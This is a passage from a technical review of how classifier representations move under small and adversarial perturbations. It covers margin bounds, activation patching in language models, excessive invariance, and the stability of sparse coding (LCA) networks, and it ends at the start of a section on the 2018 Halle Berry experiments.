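They used the result to identify images whose labels are unlikely to change under six mild edits, such as a slight rotation or blur. For each image in an unlabelled set, they applied the edits and recorded √2 times the largest movement of the image's scores. They chose a threshold that only a small share of these values exceed, for example about 5%. A new image passes if its margin is above the threshold, which can be checked without computing its edited versions. With the 5% threshold, the probability that an image passes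 and then changes label under one of the edits is at most 5%, and the bound held in all 84 runs. The bound requires new images to come from the same source as the first set, and it does not cover adversarial perturbations.

### Movement that the readout does not use

The inequality gives only a sufficient condition, so a representation can move much further than m/D without changing the label. Only the part of v that lies in the span of the differences between weight vectors affects the leads. In the MNIST networks of Ismalej and colleagues, the representation has 64 dimensions and there are ten classes. The differences between ten weight vectors span at most nine dimensions, so the representation can move any distance in the remaining 55 or more without changing any lead.

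When the representation moves in a random direction, these nine dimensions contain on average only 9/64, or 14%, of the squared length of the movement. Most of the Euclidean distance is then irrelevant to the label. An adversarial perturbation is different because the attacker follows the gradient of the loss, which depends on the representation only through the class scores. Two perturbations that move the representation equally far can therefore have very different effects on accuracy.

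Movement along the nine dimensions can also be harmless. If it increases the correct class's lead over every rival, the label becomes more secure.

### Small movements and wrong labels

A very small movement can change the label if the margin is small. With a margin of 0.01 and a D of 2, a movement of 0.005 can be enough. If typical images lie 20 units apart, the normalised displacement is 0.00025, which looks like almost perfect stability.

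Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, observed this effect in text classifiers. They trained 180 models and ran the same text through each under different server settings. Some settings, such as the number of texts processed together, change only the arithmetic and can affect rounding. Changing these settings altered labels only where the two leading classes were nearly tied. The probabilities were less stable than the labels. With a low-precision number format, changing the number of texts per batch moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between classes. Another setting changed the position that some models assigned to each word, and therefore the network's input. It altered labels across a wide range of confidence. Confident predictions kept their labels despite rounding errors, which supports the role of the margin in label stability, although these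 experiments did not perturb the text itself.

A stable label can also be wrong. The inequality still holds when an incorrect class leads by 1.2, so a small movement leaves the error in place. Kalita and Singh found many stable errors in models trained on OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans, partly because the classes occur in different proportions in the training and test images. Correcting for this difference closed about 40% of the gap between the predictions' consistency and their accuracy.

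They also tested whether instability helps predict errors. They scored each prediction by how consistent its label and confidence stayed across the six edits, and compared this score with the model's confidence on the unedited image. Across 201 evaluations on clean data, the consistency score was worse than confidence at identifying errors in every family of models. On ordinary images, measuring how much the scores moved added almost nothing to knowing the margin. Among images with similar margins, this movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

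Attacked images were an exception. Under projected gradient descent with an l-infinity limit of 2/255, the consistency score distinguished clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.37, which is below 0.5 because the models were usually more confident about the attacked images than the clean ones. The labels of the attacked images were nevertheless fragile under mild edits. An attacker who knows about the test can look for perturbations that pass it, although far fewer attacks then succeed.

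### Accuracy and displacement in 48 small networks

Ismalej and colleagues compared accuracy with how far the representation moved in their 45 adversarially trained MNIST networks, three for each combination of attack and strength, and in three undefended ones. The three attacks were the fast gradient sign method, one that scales the gradient to a fixed l2 length, and one that changes only the pixel with the steepest gradient, by the full ε. They call this last one the l-infinity attack, although the fast gradient sign method obeys the same limit. They trained each network on only 1,000 images, and the undefended ones classified 89.3% of clean test images correctly.

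The l-infinity-trained network was the most robust to the attack used in its training. At medium strength, it lost 4.4 percentage points of accuracy, while the other two kinds of defended network lost 10.5 and 11.2. But its representation moved the furthest of any defended network, with normalised displacements of 0.095, 0.153 and 0.233 at the three highest strengths, averaged over all three attacks. Its neighbour recovery among the ten nearest clean images was also the lowest, at 77%, 55% and 30%.

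The accuracy figures come from tests of unequal difficulty, because the l-infinity attack is much milder than the fast gradient sign method at the same nominal ε. The table below gives the accuracy, in percentage points, that each network loses under each attack at the strength above medium.

| Training | Fast gradient sign | l2 attack | l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
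| Fast gradient sign | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| l2 attack | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| l-infinity attack | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |

In every column, the l-infinity-trained network loses more accuracy than the other defended networks, and the same is true at medium and highest strength. Once all the networks face the same attack, l-infinity training is the weakest defence by both accuracy and displacement.

The l-infinity-trained network's raw activations also moved less in the test where it kept more accuracy. The displacements of 0.095 to 0.233 were measured on the compressed three-dimensional map, not on the 64 raw activations, and they average over three attacks, whereas the favorable accuracy figure comes from one. At the strength shown in the table, the raw activations of the l-infinity-trained network moved by 0.072 under its own attack, and those of the network trained on the fast gradient sign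 method moved by 0.145 under its own. The l-infinity-trained network's activations moved less because its perturbations were smaller, with an average l2 length of about 0.32 compared with 1.33. Per unit of input change, they moved about twice as far.

Its low neighbour recovery also depends on the map. Under its own attack at this strength, recovery was 84% on the map but 100% on the raw activations.

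Adversarial training made representations more stable overall. Displacement on the map was never larger for the defended network than for the undefended one in 45 comparisons, one for each combination of training attack, test attack and strength. But the gains in stability and accuracy were not proportional. Under the strongest fast gradient sign attack, l-infinity training reduced displacement by 28%, from 0.414 to 0.300, and the loss of accuracy by 16%, from 85.6 to 72.1 points. The margin inequality allows for this because displacement doesn't measure the direction of the movement or the distance to the boundary.

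The study is good evidence that ranking defences by their accuracy on the attack used in training can give the wrong order. It is weaker evidence that robustness conflicts with stable representations, because most of the disagreement disappears when the tests match. The networks were also very small, and each attack took only one step.

### Which layer's movement matters

In a deep network, the layer whose activations move most need not be the one responsible for the error. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared each layer's movement with its effect on errors in language models given questions with typing errors and similar corruptions. They measured movement by the cosine distance between the layer's average clean and corrupted activations. They measured the effect on errors by activation patching, in which they ran the model on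 the corrupted question, replaced one layer's activations with those from the clean question, and counted how many failed answers became correct.

Patching was reliable enough on two of the five main models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and Meta's Llama-3-8B. In both, patching tended to help less at layers where the activations had moved more, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. In Llama-3-8B, the corruption moved the activations further in later layers, but patching worked best at layer 1 and remained useful up to layer 8. One plausible explanation is that a small early change causes the large late one, so restoring an early layer lets the later layers compute normally.

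The correlations are uncertain because neighbouring layers behave alike, which leaves each correlation with the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. The negative correlation for Phi-3.5 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes both the movement and the benefit of patching as largest in early layers. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, had a positive correlation of 0.39, but patching was unreliable in that model.

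In Phi-3.5, the representations of questions that the model got wrong after corruption had moved somewhat further than those of questions it still got right. The difference was clearest in the last five of its 32 layers, but movement in the final layer alone predicted failure only weakly.

A model whose representation moves less in raw cosine distance can still be less robust than another model. Under three kinds of typing error not used in the main experiments, Llama-3-8B's final layer moved by 0.066 to 0.105, and Phi-3.5's by 0.016 to 0.023. Yet Llama-3-8B kept 87–90% of the answers it had got right on clean questions, while Phi-3.5 kept only 60–72%. The raw distances do not prove that Llama-3-8B is less stable in a meaningful sense, because they do not account for how far apart unrelated questions lie in each model.

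Labiosa and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by training small add-on modules, called adapters, in different layers. Adapters in the early and middle layers usually made it worse. In Llama-3-8B, adapters in layers 5 to 9 lowered accuracy on corrupted questions by 6.4 percentage points, while adapters in layers 27 to 31 raised it by 1.1. An adapter applies a learned correction to every input, whereas patching inserts the exact clean activations, and an early adapter disturbs all the layers after it. In one group of Phi-3.5's middle layers, adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's activations reduced accuracy by a further 1.2 to 3.9 points.

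### Excessive invariance

A network can also fail because its representation or label stays the same when the true class changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call an input that exploits this an invariance-based adversarial example. Their definition applies to any layer. If two images of different classes have the same representation at a layer, no readout from that layer can tell them apart. If only their labels are the same, the representations may still differ, and a better readout could recover the difference.

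One of their examples is a digit classifier that first sets each pixel to black or white, using a threshold of half brightness. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so changes of nearly 0.5 per pixel usually leave the thresholded image unchanged. If that image is the representation, its displacement is zero on any measure. But someone can turn a 1 into a 4 by drawing the extra strokes in a grey just below the threshold. People then see a 4, but the network still receives the same black-and-white 1.

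A second example shows that high test accuracy can hide the fault. A classifier has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It computes the distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, and it still gets nearly every test point right. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by enlarging only those ten coordinates, which takes a movement of about 0.7 for a typical point. The classifier's answer cannot change, because it ignores those coordinates. Ordinary adversarial perturbations that keep a point on the same sphere work only on the outer points. Testing for only one of these two kinds of failure would make half of the points look safe.

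Robustness training can cause excessive invariance because it trains the classifier to keep its label constant within a fixed distance of each training image. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance d apart. If a classifier labels both correctly and keeps its label constant within a distance r of one and r′ of the other, then r + r′ ≤ d. If the fixed distance used in training is larger than the true classes allow, the classifier can keep its label constant over that distance only by mislabeling some images.

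Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, argues that deep networks tend to become invariant to features that do not help separate the training classes, and that adversarial training makes use of this tendency. For example, if a feature differs by 0.2 between two classes and the attacker may change it by 0.3, it no longer predicts the label reliably during training, so the network learns to ignore it. Ignoring the feature is useful if it correlates with the label only by accident, but harmful if it is the stroke that distinguishes a 3 from a 5. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the harm to features that are too robust, meaning that they predict the label in the training data but stay the same when a small change to the input alters its true class.

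The first experimental evidence that robustness training makes the problem worse was mixed. Jacobsen and colleagues altered MNIST digits to resemble digits of another class, and 40 people judged the results. With an l-infinity limit of 0.3, people saw a new digit in 21 of 100 images. The defended networks almost always kept the old label, but so did the undefended one, so this test cannot show that the defences were to blame. A second method changed about 26 pixels per image by any amount, and people saw a new digit in 55 of 100 images. On those 55, the undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time, compared with 38% for a network designed to resist changes to a few pixels (about nine fewer images) and 56% for a network with l-infinity adversarial training.

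Later tests used better images. The conflict was much clearer on the hand-drawn digits of Tramèr and colleagues, where a network with a guarantee seldom agreed with people. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) used 100 of those images to test the same convolutional design before and after adversarial training. Training with an l-infinity limit of 0.3 raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 0% to 88.9%, but accuracy on the redrawn digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Because the design was the same, this is more direct evidence that the training caused the drop.

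Rauter and colleagues reduced the conflict. They generated 500 images in which a program had tried to change the digit, asked ten people what each one showed, and added these images to the adversarial training. The network then scored 79.0% under projected gradient descent and 71.0% on the redrawn digits. The human labels were essential. When an undefended network trained further on the program's own labels, which were often wrong, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9%. Training on the two kinds of image one after the other, instead of together, gave lower scores of 52.1% under projected gradient descent and 67.0% on the redrawn digits.

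Robustness training can make a network's invariances more sensible to people. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that differ greatly from a reference photograph but produce nearly the same response in a chosen unit of a network. People who sorted these images into 12 categories recognised them significantly more often when they came from a ResNet-50 with l2 robustness training than when they came from a standard one. Many changes that barely affected the standard network's response made the object unrecognisable to people. The contrast with MNIST may be due to the size of the changes allowed in training, since the limit of 0.3 used there is large enough to redraw a digit.

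## How a sparse coding network computes its representation

A sparse coding network finds the sparse code for each image by solving a small optimisation problem. An ordinary feedforward network instead computes each layer's activations once and passes them to the next layer. The main arguments that sparse codes are stable start from this difference.

### The objective

Let the columns of a matrix Φ be the dictionary patterns d₁, d₂, …, each scaled to length 1, and let the vector a hold the amount of each pattern. Then Φa is the reconstruction of the image x, and the sparse code is the vector a that minimises

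E(a) = ½‖x − Φa‖₂² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the amounts, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

Suppose a dictionary has two patterns whose overlap d₁·d₂ is 0.6 (it would be 0 for perpendicular patterns and 1 for identical ones), λ is 0.1, and amounts cannot be negative. If the image is d₁, the code (1, 0) reproduces it exactly and has a penalty of 0.1. The code (0.9, 0) leaves an error of 0.1d₁, which adds 0.005 to the total, but its penalty is 0.09. Its total of 0.095 is the lowest possible, so (0.9, 0) is the sparse code.

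The l1 penalty sets many amounts to exactly zero because its slope is λ however small the amount is. Using a little of a pattern reduces the reconstruction error at a rate equal to the pattern's overlap with the part of the image not yet reconstructed. If this overlap is below λ, using the pattern would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error, so its amount stays at zero. In the example, the part not yet reconstructed is 0.1d₁. Its overlap with d₂ is 0.06, which is below λ, so the amount of d₂ stays at zero. A penalty on the squared amounts would give almost every pattern a nonzero amount, because its slope vanishes near zero.

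Springer and colleagues first state the problem with a penalty on the number of patterns used, then replace it with the l1 penalty so they can differentiate the objective. The replacement also makes the objective easier to minimize. Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell (2011) point out in *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation* that a penalty on the count creates many local minima. The l1 version is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one.

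The network learns its dictionary from unlabelled images. It alternates between finding the codes for a batch of images with the dictionary fixed and adjusting each pattern by a small multiple of

(x − Φa) aₖ

Each dictionary update moves every pattern in use towards whatever the code failed to reconstruct. The dictionary is often overcomplete, meaning it has more patterns than the image has pixels. It is learned without class labels, so the patterns describe what images are made of rather than what separates one class from another. Springer and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why their network should resist perturbations designed for convolutional networks. The other reason is the way the network computes its code.

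### Drive, decay, inhibition and threshold

The objective has no general formula for its minimum. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Rozell and colleagues proposed in 2008, finds the minimum with a recurrent network that has one neuron per pattern. Neuron k has an internal state uₖ, comparable to the membrane potential of a biological neuron, and an activation aₖ, which is its entry in the code. The state changes over time according to

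τ duₖ/dt = dₖ·x − uₖ − Σⱼ≠ₖ (dₖ·dⱼ) aⱼ

where τ sets the speed. The activation follows from the state:

aₖ = uₖ − λ if uₖ > λ, and 0 otherwise

The first term, dₖ·x, is the drive. It measures how well the neuron's pattern matches the image, and it stays constant while the network runs. In the example, the image d₁ gives neuron 1 a drive of 1 and neuron 2 a drive of 0.6.

The second term, −uₖ, is decay, which shrinks the state at a rate proportional to its size. With drive and decay alone, each neuron's state would rise towards its drive and settle there, at 1 for neuron 1 and 0.6 for neuron 2.

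The sum is the inhibition from other neurons. Each active neuron j inhibits neuron k by j's activation times the overlap between their patterns, so neurons with perpendicular patterns don't inhibit each other. The weights between two neurons are the same in both directions, but the inhibition is usually unequal because the more active neuron exerts more of it.

The threshold sets the activation of weakly supported neurons to zero and reduces the activation of the rest by λ. It equals the penalty constant because the l1 objective requires an active neuron's state and activation to differ by λ.

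In the example, both states start at zero and rise, and neuron 1 crosses the threshold first. Neuron 2 also becomes active, and its activation reaches about 0.17 after 1.2 time constants (multiples of τ). By then neuron 1's activation is 0.55 and still rising, and its inhibition brings neuron 2's activation back to zero after about five time constants. Neuron 1 settles at an activation of 0.9, so neuron 2 receives an inhibition of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This leaves neuron 2 with a state of 0.06, below the threshold. The resulting code, (0.9, 0), minimizes the objective.

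A simulation that stopped after 1.2 time constants would instead give about (0.55, 0.17), so the definition of the representation has to include the length of the run. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) used 75 or 120 steps for networks trained on patches of natural images.

### The same image in a feedforward layer

A feedforward layer with the same patterns and threshold leaves out the inhibition. Each neuron computes

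aₖ = max(0, dₖ·x − λ)

which is an ordinary rectified layer with a constant of −λ. For the image d₁, the result is (0.9, 0.5). Neuron 2 responds strongly although the image contains none of its pattern separately from d₁, simply because the two patterns overlap. As a code in the sense of the objective, (0.9, 0.5) is poor. Its cost is 0.24, compared with 0.095 for the sparse code.

Paiton and colleagues call the feedforward layer's nonlinearity pointwise because each neuron applies it to its own input alone. In an LCA network, a neuron's activation depends on which other neurons are active, and they call this a population nonlinearity.

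If a perturbation adds 0.1d₂ to the image, the drives rise to 1.06 and 0.7. The feedforward layer's activations move by about 0.117, to (0.96, 0.6). The LCA network's activations move by about 0.053, less than half as far, and settle at (0.9375, 0.0375).

| | Code for d₁ | Code for d₁ + 0.1d₂ | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.96, 0.6) | 0.117 |
| LCA network | (0.9, 0) | (0.9375, 0.0375) | 0.053 |

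The difference is larger when the movement is scaled by the distance between the codes for d₁ and d₂, which is 1.27 in the LCA network and 0.57 in the feedforward layer. The perturbation moves the sparse code by 4% of that distance and the feedforward code by 21%. In this example, competition both reduces the movement and increases the distance between the codes of the two patterns.

The sparse code's advantage in raw distance depends on the size of the perturbation. Until the added amount of d₂ reaches 0.0625, neuron 2 stays below the threshold and only neuron 1 responds, with a gain of 0.6. Beyond that point, neuron 1 stops changing and neuron 2 responds with a gain of 1. The feedforward layer's gain is 1.17 throughout. For a perturbation of 0.5d₂, the sparse code moves 0.44 and the feedforward code moves 0.58, a much smaller relative difference than for small perturbations. The direction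 matters even more, because once both neurons are active, a change along d₁ − d₂ moves the sparse code further than the feedforward one.

### Resting states

The comparison above assumes that the network always settles at the same code for the same image. Springer and colleagues say the original LCA paper proved that the network converges to the optimum. According to Balavoine and colleagues, that paper showed only that the objective never rises as the network runs, which does not rule out that the network drifts forever or stops before reaching the minimum.

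Balavoine and colleagues proved that the network's resting points are critical points of the objective, which for the l1 penalty are its global minima. If the minimum is unique, the network converges to it from any starting state. Neurons cross the threshold only a finite number of times on the way, and under further conditions the network's distance from the minimum shrinks exponentially.

When more than one code minimizes the objective, the code an LCA network settles on can depend on its starting state. Suppose a dictionary contains the same pattern twice and the image is that pattern. The codes (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) all give the same reconstruction and the same penalty, and the network can settle on any of them. The first two are 1.27 apart, so two runs on the same image from different starting states could show a large change in the code without any perturbation. Exact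 duplicates are an extreme case, but an overcomplete dictionary does not guarantee a unique minimum, so every run should start from the same state when measuring stability.

### Top-down feedback

Deep sparse coding (DSC) stacks several sparse coding layers, each of which reconstructs the layer below it. The design comes from *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (Kim, Hannan and Kenyon, 2017). Their network receives a colour photograph of a face and a picture of the person's printed name. Separate layers encode the photograph and the name, and a joint top layer, P1, encodes both. The network uses small patterns that can appear at any position, like the filters of a convolutional network, instead of patterns that cover the whole image.

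A sparse code is a poor input for another round of sparse coding because it consists mostly of zeros. Earlier stacked models therefore pooled or otherwise smoothed the code between layers. Kim and colleagues instead pass on the internal states u, most of which are not zero. This weakens one possible source of stability, because a change that leaves a neuron below its threshold does not affect that layer's code but does change the state passed to the next layer.

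The layer above has its own dictionary and code, which together give a prediction p of the states in the layer below. Kim and colleagues take the prediction error u − p and subtract it from the equation for the lower layer:

τ du/dt = Φᵀx − u − (ΦᵀΦ − I)a − (u − p)

The first three terms are the drive, decay and inhibition from before, written for all neurons at once, with I as the identity matrix. The last term pushes each state toward the prediction.

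The effect of feedback on stability depends on how the upper layer's prediction, p, changes with the input. For one neuron, let D be its drive minus the inhibition it receives. Without feedback, the neuron's state settles at D. With feedback, it settles at (D + p)/2. If a perturbation raises D by 0.1 and p stays the same, the state rises by 0.05, half as much as it would without feedback. If p also rises by 0.1, the state rises by the full 0.1, and if p rises by more, feedback amplifies the perturbation.

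Kim and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on a small network trained on 50 handwritten and 50 printed characters, each either a "B" or a "13". They gave it a handwritten character that could be read as either. In the joint layer, the character's code was 0.351 from the centre of the codes for B and 0.421 from the centre for 13. In the handwriting layer, its code was almost equally far from both centres, at 0.6123 from B and 0.6131 from 13.

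They then added a printed 13 to the input and left the handwriting unchanged. The joint layer's code became closer to 13 (a distance of 0.376) than to B (0.501), as one would expect in any network that combines two inputs. The handwriting layer's code also became closer to 13 (0.402) than to B (0.427). That layer has no direct connection to the printed text, so the change must have come from feedback.

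The demonstration uses a single ambiguous image, which was closer to B in the handwriting layer by only 0.0008, so very little was needed to change its interpretation. It still shows that a lower layer's code depends on more than that layer's own input. This makes the code more stable when the upper layer settles on the right interpretation, but a wrong prediction pulls the lower layer away from a code that may have been right.

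### The attractor argument

Springer and colleagues argue that feedback makes DSC robust by helping the network settle on one interpretation. Neurons in an early layer see only a small patch, which may contain features of both a cat and a dog, and a feedforward network may activate neurons for both. In a DSC network, if a neuron for dogs becomes active in a higher layer, its feedback strengthens the dog features in the layer below and suppresses the cat features there.

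They describe the final state as an attractor, a state the network returns to after a small disturbance. An attractor's basin is the set of all starting states that lead to it. In their account, small changes to the image do not easily push the representation out of the correct basin. *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples* (2020) takes up the same theme, with experiments that relate top-down processes to the robustness of human perception.

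The argument assumes that stability to changes in the network's state implies stability to changes in its input. A basin is the set of starting states that lead to the same attractor when the image is fixed. Perturbing the image changes the drive, which moves the attractor. In a single LCA layer with a unique minimum, the basin contains every possible state, so the representation can never leave it. Even so, the code in the two-pattern example moved by 0.053 when the image changed. Convergence to an attractor therefore does not limit how far apart the attractors of two similar images can be.

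With several layers and feedback, the network may have more than one attractor for the same image, a case that the proof by Balavoine and colleagues does not cover. Several attractors could help if the network kept its state from one image to the next, because a small change would then leave it near its earlier code. But if each run starts from zero, a tiny change to an image near the edge of a basin of attraction could lead to a very different code. Experiments are needed to show which effect is stronger. Springer and colleagues found that the top layer's code moved little under the perturbations they tried, as expected from the attractor argument, but they did not map the basins or test the same network without feedback. The top layer has no layer above it, so feedback can stabilise its code only indirectly, by steadying the states it receives from below.

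### Surfaces of equal response

Paiton and colleagues give a more precise explanation for a single LCA layer without feedback. They consider all the images that produce the same response in one neuron. These images form a surface in the space of possible images, and the shape of that surface determines which changes to an image leave the neuron's response the same.

The images that produce the same response in a pointwise neuron form a flat surface, because the response depends on the image only through dₖ·x and does not change when anything perpendicular to dₖ is added. With an LCA neuron, the same addition may activate a neighbour, which then inhibits the first neuron. The image must then contain more of dₖ to restore the original response, so the surface bends away from the origin.

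The bend appears in the two-pattern network. Let v be the direction perpendicular to d₁ on the side of d₂, so that d₂ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8v. Changing the image from d₁ to d₁ + 0.25v leaves neuron 1 at 0.9 in the feedforward network. In the LCA network, neuron 2 rises to 0.25 and inhibits neuron 1, which falls to 0.75. With 0.25v still in the image, neuron 1 returns to 0.9 only if the amount of d₁ rises from 1 to 1.15.

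The surface has a single crease with two neurons but can bend in many directions with more. Paiton and colleagues measured this bending in LCA networks trained on 256-pixel patches of natural images. For each of 100 neurons, they took 600 flat slices through the space of images, all containing the neuron's pattern, and recorded the response at 900 points in each slice. They repeated this for networks with 512, 1,024 and 2,560 neurons. The surfaces bent outwards in nearly all slices relevant to real images, and the bending was strongest in the largest network.

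This makes LCA neurons more selective. Paiton and colleagues compared them with linear neurons that had the same patterns, and counted the natural image patches that drove each neuron to at least half its maximum response. LCA neurons responded this strongly to fewer patches, and those patches resembled the neuron's pattern more closely. This selectivity differs from invariance, because an LCA neuron responds to some changes that don't affect a pointwise neuron. In the example above, adding 0.25v changed neuron 1's response in the LCA network but not in the feedforward network.

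According to Paiton and colleagues, the benefit comes from the direction of attacks. An attacker who wants to raise a neuron's response follows the gradient, which is perpendicular to the surface of equal response. Every step is parallel to dₖ for a pointwise neuron, whereas the bend in an LCA neuron's surface turns the path towards dₖ and then along it.

In the two-pattern network, suppose the attack starts at d₁ + 0.25v and tries to raise neuron 1's output. Against the feedforward layer, it adds d₁ and leaves the 0.25v in place. Against the LCA network, the steepest direction is 0.8d₁ − 0.6v, so the attack adds d₁ and removes v until neuron 2 becomes inactive at 1.27d₁ + 0.05v, then adds only d₁. The resulting image looks more like neuron 1's pattern. If the patterns are parts of real digits, the attacker has to draw something that a person would also recognise as part of a digit.

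The geometry explains the direction of the perturbation but not its size. In the example, neuron 1's gain along the steepest direction is 1.25 in the LCA network and 1 in the feedforward layer, so at first the attacker needs a smaller change to raise the LCA neuron by a given amount. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not directly address size, but they believe the bend forces attackers to make larger changes. They expect the effect to weaken when a deeper classifier follows the LCA layer or the images are more complicated, since an attack on the label does not simply maximise one neuron.

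### Attacks on classifiers with an LCA layer

To test the prediction about size, Paiton and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 photographs converted to greyscale and cropped to 28 by 28 pixels. One network in each pair had an LCA first layer, which learned its dictionary without labels, followed by a classifier trained on the codes. The other was a conventional fully connected network with the same number of trainable weights. The researchers varied the number of layers and the number of neurons in the first layer.

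Test accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

| Images | Layers | First-layer neurons | With LCA | Without LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 768 | 98.45 | 98.40 |
| MNIST | 2 | 1,568 | 98.76 | 98.04 |
| MNIST | 3 | 768 | 98.58 | 98.10 |
| MNIST | 3 | 1,568 | 98.60 | 98.16 |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | 2 | 1,568 | 56 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | 2 | 3,136 | 59 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | 3 | 1,568 | 68 | 71 |
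| CIFAR-10, greyscale | 3 | 3,136 | 69 | 70 |

The LCA networks were slightly more accurate on MNIST and 1 to 5 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10. Paiton and colleagues call the effect on accuracy insignificant, which describes the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 results.

The attack picked a wrong label at random for each of the 10,000 test images and changed the pixels in steps of 0.005 until the network gave that label a probability of 90%. The perturbation could be any size as long as pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. The measure of robustness was the average squared change per pixel, so a larger value means the attack needed a larger perturbation.

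A stopping rule based on confidence is fair only if confidence means the same thing in both networks. Multiplying all class scores by a positive constant changes the probabilities but not the predicted label, so a network with small scores would look robust only because its confidence seldom reaches 90%. To prevent this, Paiton and colleagues rescaled each network's scores until the average gap between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same for both networks in a pair. The gaps differed by less than 0.01 percentage points on MNIST and by at most 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

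The LCA networks needed larger perturbations on average in all but one case. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and smaller with three layers than with two, as Paiton and colleagues had predicted. Adding neurons to the first layer did not clearly help, although their theory suggests it should, because larger dictionaries produce more strongly curved surfaces. Paiton and colleagues suspect that their largest networks were still too small. The surfaces had changed little between 512 and 1,024 neurons, but much more at 2,560, ten times the number of pixels.

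The target digit was generally easier to recognise in attacks on the LCA networks. In one example, the attack turned a 1 into an image that the LCA network labelled as a 3 with 90% confidence, and that also looked like a 3 to the eye. On CIFAR-10, the target class was not recognisable in attacks on either kind of network. Paiton and colleagues judged these resemblances by eye, without a numerical measure.

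A recurrent network can appear robust because its gradients are too distorted to guide an attack. Paiton and colleagues inspected the gradients by hand and found that the attack always reached 90% confidence, usually well before its limit of 500 steps. On the smallest pair of MNIST networks, they also ran a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a perturbation with a small l2 norm, and the LCA network again required the larger change. These checks make distorted gradients an unlikely explanation for the result on small networks. *LCANets* placed LCA layers inside convolutional networks and found that the resulting networks were not very robust to white-box attacks.

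The experiment does not isolate the effect of competition between neurons. The LCA layer learned from images alone, whereas the first layer of the conventional network learned from labels. On MNIST, that first layer also used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and the LCA layer did not. Either difference could affect the perturbation size. A better control would be a feedforward layer with the LCA network's dictionary, like the one Paiton and colleagues used to study selectivity.

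Sparsity may not be essential either. In 2018, Schott and colleagues proposed an MNIST classifier that fits a separate generative model of each digit to the image and compares the fits. Its codes are dense and have fewer entries than the image has pixels, but each entry's value depends on the others during fitting, as in an LCA network. Paiton and colleagues suggest that curved response surfaces could also explain this classifier's robustness. If so, the benefit comes from computing all the entries jointly, and a dense code could provide it too. The comparison is inconclusive because the classifier also lacks an ordinary readout, which Schott and colleagues believed would have made it vulnerable.

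The stopping rule also limits what the results mean for robustness. The label changes before the wrong class reaches 90%, and Paiton and colleagues did not measure how large a perturbation was needed to change the label. An LCA network could lose the correct label under a smaller perturbation than its partner and still need a larger one to reach 90%.

They also did not measure how far the code itself moved. A more stable code would explain the larger perturbations, but so would a larger margin or movement that the readout does not use. Measuring the movement requires comparing the codes for clean and perturbed inputs, as Springer and colleagues did in 2018.

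## The 2018 comparison of deep sparse coding with convolutional networks

Springer and colleagues trained a deep sparse coding (DSC) classifier and several convolutional networks to tell photographs of the actor Halle Berry from photographs of other people. They then altered the photographs slightly and measured how far each network's representation moved. The DSC representation moved least under every alteration. The figures below come from the second version of their preprint, dated 20 November 2018.

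### The earlier Halle Berry model

The experiment used the DSC network that Kim and colleagues had built in 2017. The choice of Halle Berry as its subject comes from a 2005 neuroscience study, in which Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded single neurons in eight epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. One patient had a neuron that fired both for pictures of Berry and for her written name.

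Kim and colleagues trained and tested the network on faces and printed names, using 5,763 colour photographs (64 by 64 pixels) of 2,189 people. Most of the photographs came from the public collection Labeled Faces in the Wild. They added photographs of Halle Berry from the web until they had 370, more than for anyone except George W. Bush, who had 530. Two layers encode the face and one encodes the name, all below the joint layer P1, which has 512 neurons.

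One P1 neuron, number 326, responded strongly to either Halle Berry's face or her name on its own. Its response to other people was nearly always weaker. A threshold on this neuron's response identified her face with nearly 90% accuracy. Other neurons responded in the same way to Bush, Colin Powell and Gerhard Schröder. Neuron 326 also responded more to pictures of Halle Berry dressed as Catwoman than to pictures of two other actors in the same role.

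For comparison, Kim and colleagues built a feedforward autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from an internal code, with the same layout as the DSC network. The autoencoder used ordinary convolutional layers and an l1 penalty on its activations. In the DSC network, 306 of the 512 joint neurons responded to both faces and names, compared with 27 in the autoencoder. The autoencoder's three most active neurons for Halle Berry did not respond to names.

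This comparison is fairly well controlled, because both networks learned to reconstruct the same pictures. But the autoencoder merges the two inputs by adding them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the joint layer's sparsity. It also concerns a different kind of invariance, since a neuron that responds to both a face and a name could still be very sensitive to a small change in the face's pixels. Springer and colleagues tested small changes, but they compared DSC with standard image classifiers, not with the autoencoder.

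### Networks and altered photographs

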